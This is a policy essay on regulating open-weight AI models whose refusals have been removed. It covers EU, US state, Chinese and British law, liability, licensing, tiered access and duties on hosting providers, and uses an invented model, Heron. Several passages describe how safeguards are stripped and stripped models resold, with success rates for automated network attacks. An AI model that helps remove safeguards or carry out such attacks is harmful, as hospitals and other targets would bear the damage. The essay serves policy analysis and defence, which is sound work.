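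Britain's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 contained an offence of possessing, making or supplying an image generator built or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years. Such an offence can apply only to what people do after it comes into force.

American federal law on AI-generated intimate images focuses on the images rather than the models that make them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover publishing a model that can make such images.

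A ban on tools is easier to write for child abuse images than for hacking or biology, because an image generator tuned to produce such images has no legitimate customers, while a model that writes exploits has thousands of them.

### Who is responsible in practice?

If a large American company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights, EU law requires it to evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. The exemption for open models doesn't remove these duties. California's SB 53 counts publishing the weights as deployment, because its definition includes making a model available for modification and copying. The company must publish its safety plan and a summary of its risk assessments, and it can't mislead the public about either. It doesn't need a permit, and SB 53 allows the release if the company's own plan does. The act doesn't require the company to test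 how the model behaves after someone removes its refusals.

A hobbyist then removes the model's safeguards at home and reposts it for free. The hobbyist's compute is far below the EU threshold, and the AI Act's rules on supplying models apply only to commercial activity. The hobbyist is not a frontier developer under any of the three state acts. The original developer could sue for breach of the licence if the licence forbids the change and the developer can identify the hobbyist. Criminal law could apply if the hobbyist meant to help a particular crime, or if the model were a banned image generator. If the hobbyist posts an ordinary language model with no such purpose, probably nobody has broken a law.

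The RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person caused the harm. The developer could therefore blame the hobbyist, who has no duties under the act.

A company that sells hosted access to the stripped model is easier to find and regulate, but few current rules were written for such companies. In the EU, the original developer normally remains the provider of the model. The hosting company would become the provider only if the developer had excluded Europe or if the changes to the model were significant enough. The hosting company may also have duties for the product it builds around the model, such as telling customers they are dealing with an AI.

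In the United States, SB 53 doesn't seem to apply to the hosting company, because the company didn't train the model. The same is probably true of the start-up in Palo Alto that sells a stripped version of GLM-5.3. New York and Illinois forbid large frontier developers to "operate" a frontier model there without a disclosure statement. Only those developers have to file the statement, so the penalties for not having one don't seem to cover hosting companies. A prosecutor might still try to use the penalty clauses against a hosting company, because they refer to "any person" who operates a model without a statement. In China, by contrast, a company offering the same service to the public would have to control what the model produces.

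The three state acts do not require the hosting company to check its customers' identities, keep logs or add classifiers. The company could be guilty as an accomplice if it knowingly helped a customer commit a crime, but it is less likely to know about the crime if it never asks what its customers are doing.

A customer who uses a model to break into a hospital's network commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand. The June order directs the Attorney General to give priority to such cases, using existing offences. These include cases against people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully for a criminal purpose, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Prosecutors still have to identify the attacker, which is harder if the model ran on a private machine.

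A developer can follow its safety plan and release a model, a hobbyist with no legal duties can remove the safeguards, and a company can host the result without checking how it will be used. The first person to break a law may be the one who uses the model to attack a hospital. A court might still hold the developer, the hobbyist or the hosting company liable for negligence, but the hospital would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and that the stripped model, rather than the attacker's own skill, made the attack possible.

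## Which further rules could govern unsafeguarded models?

Some proposals would close the gaps in current law for people who repost stripped models and companies that sell access to them. Others would apply before a developer publishes the weights, or would protect the likely targets of an attack regardless of which model the attacker uses.

An invented model, Heron, makes the proposals easier to compare. It has one trillion parameters, and its developer plans to publish the weights. Training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. Heron refuses to attack a simulated company network, but when its refusals are removed, it completes the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3. In this example, three in ten is the highest success rate that a careful developer or regulator would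 accept from an open-weight model.

### Testing the stripped model first

The most modest proposal would require developers of highly capable open-weight models to test them with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did voluntarily with gpt-oss. Heron would pass any test that left its refusals on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats this worst-case test as a necessary step before release and recommends that auditors have full access to the weights. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or how the model is released.

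The framework distinguishes four kinds of user: ordinary users with ready-made bypass tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and actors with as much data and computing power as a model developer. Publication gives all of them the weights at once, and they can share copies with the safeguards removed, so the test has to simulate the best-equipped attacker even if most users are amateurs.

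Toh and Jain object that a test covers only the model the developer tested. Other people will fine-tune it, merge it with other models or build it into an agent, and nobody has to test these derivatives before using them. So a good result can't prove that a model is safe to publish. A bad result is more informative, because if the developer's own attack brings Heron to six in ten, outsiders can presumably do the same.

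A developer that is free to ignore the result may publish anyway. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Sexton proposes compulsory vetting of all frontier models released in the United States, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or by government-licensed private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, relies on private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during its development. But as Sexton points out, the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before publication whether to block a model. Heron's weights could therefore be public before the Secretary's order arrived.

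Vetting could also fail if an agency took years over a model that will be out of date in months, a president used the power against a company he dislikes, or auditors paid by developers approved models too easily. Sexton proposes published reasons, time limits, reversible decisions and a larger budget for the centre, which has about $15 million a year and in his view needs at least $100 million. Reversibility works well for closed models, but a regulator that approves the release of open weights can't undo that decision, though it can still reverse a refusal. For Heron, the best version might be a temporary block that expires on a fixed date unless the regulator publishes evidence for extending it.

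### A framework from an open-weight developer

Z.ai, one of the leading publishers of open weights, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework is voluntary and applies only to models near the frontier, so it would exempt most open models. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control, because Z.ai and Concordia AI see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely.

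It uses two kinds of limit from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger protection. The developer judges where a model stands using four factors: deployment environment (where and under what supervision people will run the model), threat source (who or what could cause harm with it), enabling capability (what a well-equipped attacker could get out of the weights), and societal resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm). A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb.

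Heron's score of six in ten might therefore be tolerable in a closed service but too high for open weights. Resilience is harder to apply, because published weights reach well-defended and vulnerable societies on the same day. To be consistent, a developer would have to set its limit for the vulnerable societies, which the framework doesn't require.

The judgement places a model in one of three zones:

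- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because even stripped or maliciously retrained versions would pose a broadly acceptable risk.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers first or offering the model only as a hosted service.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Heron would be yellow or red, depending on where the red line for hacking is. In the yellow zone, its developer might give security firms hosted access for three months so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had the model. But a staged release doesn't change what the weights can do once they are released. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and by September a start-up was selling a version without refusals. If Z.ai applied the green-zone rule, it must have considered the risk from such versions acceptable. The framework doesn't include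 the test results outsiders would need to check this.

It also doesn't include numbers. It recommends that the developer make a "holistic judgment" and doesn't specify how much stricter the limits for open weights should be. Models well below the closed frontier need only light measures, so as the frontier advances, Heron might qualify for them in a year without having become any less dangerous. It partly corrects for this by asking developers to review periodically whether a series of small increases has added up.

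The framework's defenders can reasonably argue that fixed numbers would soon be out of date, and that open-weight developers are more likely to follow rules that one of them helped to write. But no regulator enforces the framework, so public pressure is the main sanction, and the public can't tell whether a developer has complied unless the developer publishes its scores.

### Two other tiered schemes

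*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, also replaces the choice between open and closed with degrees of access. Toh and Jain's accessibility model does the same. The two differ mainly in who decides how much access to give.

| | Concordia AI and Z.ai | Centre for Future Generations | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tier | The developer | Developers, using standards from AI safety institutes | Independent public bodies |
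| Basis | Capability, likely users, setting and society's defences | Demonstrated safety against specific threats | Capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record |
| Access in the middle tier | Staged release, hosted access, gated downloads | Downloads for verified researchers, isolated test environments | Registration and identity checks that tighten with capability |
| Most capable models | Unpublished if they cross a red line | Possibly never open | Never open |

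*Beyond the Binary* suggests giving weights above a safety threshold only to researchers with credentials, the way the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Heron's developer could do this, but one leaked copy would make the model public permanently, and weights from Meta and Mistral have leaked before. The proposal's other option is safer because researchers would experiment with the model in a sandbox, or isolated environment, without receiving the weights. Heron's developer would have to pay for running the sandbox.

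Toh and Jain assign a system to the highest tier that any of their four criteria indicates, and a stated educational purpose can't lower it. Heron's hacking score would put it in the top tier, where only vetted organisations get access and the operator logs their use. The autonomy criterion runs from level 0, where a system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources or start further agents. This criterion is awkward to apply to open-weight models, because a downloaded model's level depends partly on the software that other people build around it, which the model's developer can't control.

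Toh and Jain also propose that a system whose safeguards have proved removable should get the narrowest access its tier permits, or move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. Researchers have removed the safeguards of practically every open-weight model they have seriously attacked, so the rule, taken literally, would restrict even the small teaching models that Toh and Jain want to keep open. They could fix this by applying the rule only to models that would be dangerous without safeguards.

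They also propose an international standards body modelled on the one for internet protocols. Developers follow those protocols because their products wouldn't otherwise work together. Ignoring an access tier wouldn't stop a developer's products from working with others, so national laws would have to penalise developers that did so.

### Licences, and what should trigger them

A licensing law would go further than vetting by forbidding developers to publish a covered model without permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites American precedents in aircraft certification, the staged approval of medicines and nuclear power regulation. Heron's developer would have to submit the model to a regulator, which could refuse the licence or attach conditions.

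In the United States, the developer might answer that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reasons that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are made from expression and also model it, so they have a claim to the strongest protection, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use narrowly drawn means.

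Rozenshtein's argument fits a 500-gigabyte file of numbers better, since nobody reads it to learn what the developer thinks. But the courts haven't settled the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. A short deadline for the regulator and quick court review would be obvious candidates and would also limit political abuse.

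The law must also define which models need a licence. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would miss Heron, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds are becoming less reliable. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models can also do better by computing for longer when they answer. Counting the operations is difficult too, because legislators would have to decide, for instance, whether to include failed training runs or the computing that produced artificial training data.

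Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large companies, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. That would cover Heron if its developer spent enough, even if Heron itself was cheap to train. It would miss a small laboratory that distilled a strong model on a modest budget. This gap matters more for open weights than for closed services, because a small publisher's weights spread as widely as a large one's. A law could keep company spending as the main trigger and add dangerous test results as a second, but regulators would still have to find out about the small laboratory.

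China may introduce a licence of its own. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. Heron is below both the training and parameter thresholds, but its ranking might still qualify it for control. The consultation ran until 15 November, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters have to register covered transfers in the meantime.

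The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the commerce ministry's concern that non-state actors could misuse the technology against critical infrastructure. American proposals rest on similar reasoning. But according to ChinaTalk, China has recently used the list mostly for technologies that give it leverage over other countries, so misuse is unlikely to be the only motive. The ministry has also promised simplified procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. If officials approve every application automatically, the rule will create a useful record of exports but stop very few of them.

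### Should anyone be able to stop publication?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on weights can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Most countries can't train a leading model. If they can't download one either, they depend on a few foreign companies, which can raise prices, see sensitive data or withdraw the service. Gomes expects people without a supervised alternative to use unapproved tools or suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can audit them. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that people get around bans. However, it concerns office chatbots and doesn't establish that the bans made anyone less safe.

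Concentration of power is a serious harm in its own right. Davidson and colleagues consider sole access to the best systems one way a small group could seize power, and open weights make sole access harder to maintain. Outside researchers can also examine a downloaded model more closely than a hosted one. Defenders can run it themselves, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, without sending secrets to another company.

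Competition between countries is another argument against restricting open-weight models. An article in Just Security warns that ending American open-weight development would not stop Chinese progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. By early August, more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against premature limits, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, also sells the computing power used to run such models.

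The case for caution starts with the fact that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety.

A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that publication brings users a benefit b per month, and that there is a chance p that the model would cause harm H. A delay of m months gives testers a chance q of discovering the danger in time. Waiting is worthwhile if

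p × q × H > m × b.

Let p be 5%, q 50% and m three months, and let the harm equal 200 months of benefit. The left side is then 5 and the right side 3, so the developer should wait. Opponents of restriction reply that attackers would use some other model. If half the harm would happen anyway, the left side falls to 2.5. But if the other model is just as good, users can also get half the benefit from it, so the right side falls to 1.5 and the developer should still wait. Substitutes therefore weaken the case for delay much less than advocates of openness often suppose.

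Substitutes matter to the developer, which loses customers to a rival, and to a government that cares which country's models the world uses. These interests are real but separate from safety. The calculation also leaves out the concentration of power, which is a strong reason against withholding models permanently but a weak one against delaying their release by three months.

Restricting a model no better than K3 would achieve little. Heron is far ahead of any open-weight alternative, so there is a good case for a delay, provided that researchers and defenders get supervised access in the meantime. Gomes himself expects restrictions to displace less activity if governments pair them with monitored and subsidised access. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes another compromise. American laboratories would get the permission they want under competition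 law to cooperate against theft and distillation. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

### Hosting sites, inference providers and cloud companies

Once a model is published, other companies have more control over it than its developer. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai identifies hosting sites and firms that deploy models as the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring. Some opponents of restrictions reach a similar conclusion. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that export controls are failing and that governments should abandon them and pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. The International Center for Law & Economics also emphasises cloud services, identity systems and monitoring.

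A law could forbid hosting sites from distributing versions of models above a danger threshold that have been stripped of their safeguards, and fine sites that ignored a notice. A site could recognise a renamed copy of Heron using techniques that infer which original model it came from. A determined uploader can defeat these techniques or use a file-sharing network, and anyone with the original Heron can strip it again. The ban would mostly stop people who lack the skill to strip the model themselves. It should depend on a model's capability, because a ban on all stripped models would also remove thousands of small ones that can do little harm.

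Duties on inference providers would probably achieve more. Anyone who sold access to a model above the threshold would have to identify customers, keep logs, and either run classifiers or admit only vetted users. A regulator could inspect and fine these companies. The start-up that sells GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards could still serve defenders under this rule, and could also offer them Heron. Attackers could use a foreign provider or buy their own machines, but many would find that expensive or risky. A foreign provider may also want American customers and payment services, which could give it a reason to comply.

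Developers can impose some of these duties by contract. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell hosted models and have annual revenue above $20 million to enter a separate agreement with Moonshot. The article warns that customers may never see the terms. Heron's developer could use a similar agreement, with public terms, to require every large host to run classifiers. The agreement wouldn't cover small hosts or criminals. The article also notes that Microsoft's documentation makes customers responsible for evaluating the safety of models Microsoft doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones.

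A law could require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents more than a certain number of accelerators, since customers can run whatever they like on rented machines. The threshold is hard to set because Heron, compressed to four bits per parameter, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, which seven common accelerators provide. A threshold aimed at large training clusters would miss people running Heron, while one low enough to include them would also cover a great many ordinary businesses. Thousands of fraudulent accounts got past Anthropic's checks in the distillation campaigns, so criminals would get past some of these checks too. Payment records and rental logs would still give the police leads.

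Checks on cloud customers would still leave people free to run a model on their own computer, while checks on every download would restrict that too. According to another article in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to verify everyone who downloads one, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. The article recommends deciding on controls model by model.

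Gomes proposes building supervision into chips, which would log training runs and limit large jobs that lacked a verified record. A limit on large jobs wouldn't stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards, since the removal in *Badllama 3* took less than an hour on one processor. To detect such removals, the logs would have to cover nearly every small job, including private and harmless ones. Gomes acknowledges the civil-liberties problem and that the many chips already in use lack these mechanisms.

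### Liability and criminal offences

A legislature can prescribe precautions or make companies pay for harm they carelessly allow. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have done both. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, developers of the largest models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sought damages from developers that failed to do so.

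If Heron's developer had found the score of six in ten and published anyway, it would have trouble convincing a court that it took reasonable care. A developer that never tested the stripped model could plead ignorance, unless the law treated the missing test as carelessness. Liability therefore works best alongside a duty to test. Liability may also push developers to keep models closed, because a company that publishes weights can be sued for what strangers do with them years later. A law could reduce this pressure by protecting developers whose models passed an independent worst-case test before release.

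Suing the person who stripped the model is less promising, since a hobbyist who gives the model away probably can't pay for a hospital's losses. Gomes notes that liability gives commercial companies an incentive to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse. A company that sells access to stripped Heron is a more practical defendant because it has revenue and can buy insurance.

A legislature could create an offence of supplying a stripped model while intending or knowing that somebody will use it for serious crime. British law already takes this approach to hacking tools. Someone who advertised Heron on a criminal forum would be guilty even if the police never traced a particular attack to it. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent against a hobbyist who posted the same file without comment. Legislators could drop the intent requirement, but that would also criminalise researchers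 who strip models to measure their dangers. Keeping the requirement seems right, although the offence would then cover few of the people who publish stripped models today.

### Limits on foreign models

National rules on release don't bind developers in other countries, so some American officials have considered banning Chinese models. Just Security published a more gradual plan. The government would first test Chinese models and publish the results, then use what it learned to write voluntary standards that cloud companies and large buyers could adopt. The Commerce Department would restrict particular models, developers or uses only after those steps. It could rely on powers it has used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and against Chinese technology in connected cars. American companies that hosted a forbidden model or routed customers to it would face penalties.

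The case for the plan is partly about misuse. In official tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Much of the rest of the case concerns other dangers, such as propaganda and insecure code, which an American model with its safeguards removed wouldn't share.

If Heron were Chinese, such a restriction would remove it from American hosting services. Law-abiding companies would stop using it, but an attacker with a downloaded copy would be unaffected. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) objects that such bans determine who may have AI without governing what it does. They would particularly hurt start-ups, since one investor estimates that about 80% of those using open models depend on Chinese ones. One reply is that hosting is the part of the supply a government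 can reach. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A narrow duty on hosts to add safeguards to any dangerous model, foreign or domestic, would use the same chokepoint with less harm to ordinary customers.

### Defences that work against any model

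Some rules don't depend on controlling a model. Governments could require companies that make DNA to order to check every sequence against those of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious orders, or face a fine or the loss of their licence. Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework gives mandatory checks like these as an example of societal resilience. The checks would apply when an attacker tries to obtain materials, a step that participants in Hong and colleagues' trial didn't have to take. An attacker might split an order between several companies or find one in a country without the rule, so companies would need a way to compare suspicious orders, and governments would need to coordinate. The checks wouldn't reduce the danger from Heron, which lies in hacking.

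For hacking, the equivalent is fixing software flaws faster. Regulators could set deadlines for software companies to fix serious flaws and for operators of hospitals, power grids and similar services to install the fixes, and enforce them through fines or public contracts. A deadline alone won't help a hospital that can't switch off its equipment or whose technicians are already overworked, and a hurried fix can itself cause a failure. Governments would also have to pay for staff and replacement systems. Sexton also recommends a national centre for sharing information about AI threats, and updated federal procedures for responding to incidents that involve AI.

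These measures are useful to both sides of the argument over open weights, because they protect against stolen models, foreign models and models stripped of their safeguards. They also determine how much a staged release helps, since three months of early access to Heron would mainly protect the operators that installed the resulting repairs in that time.
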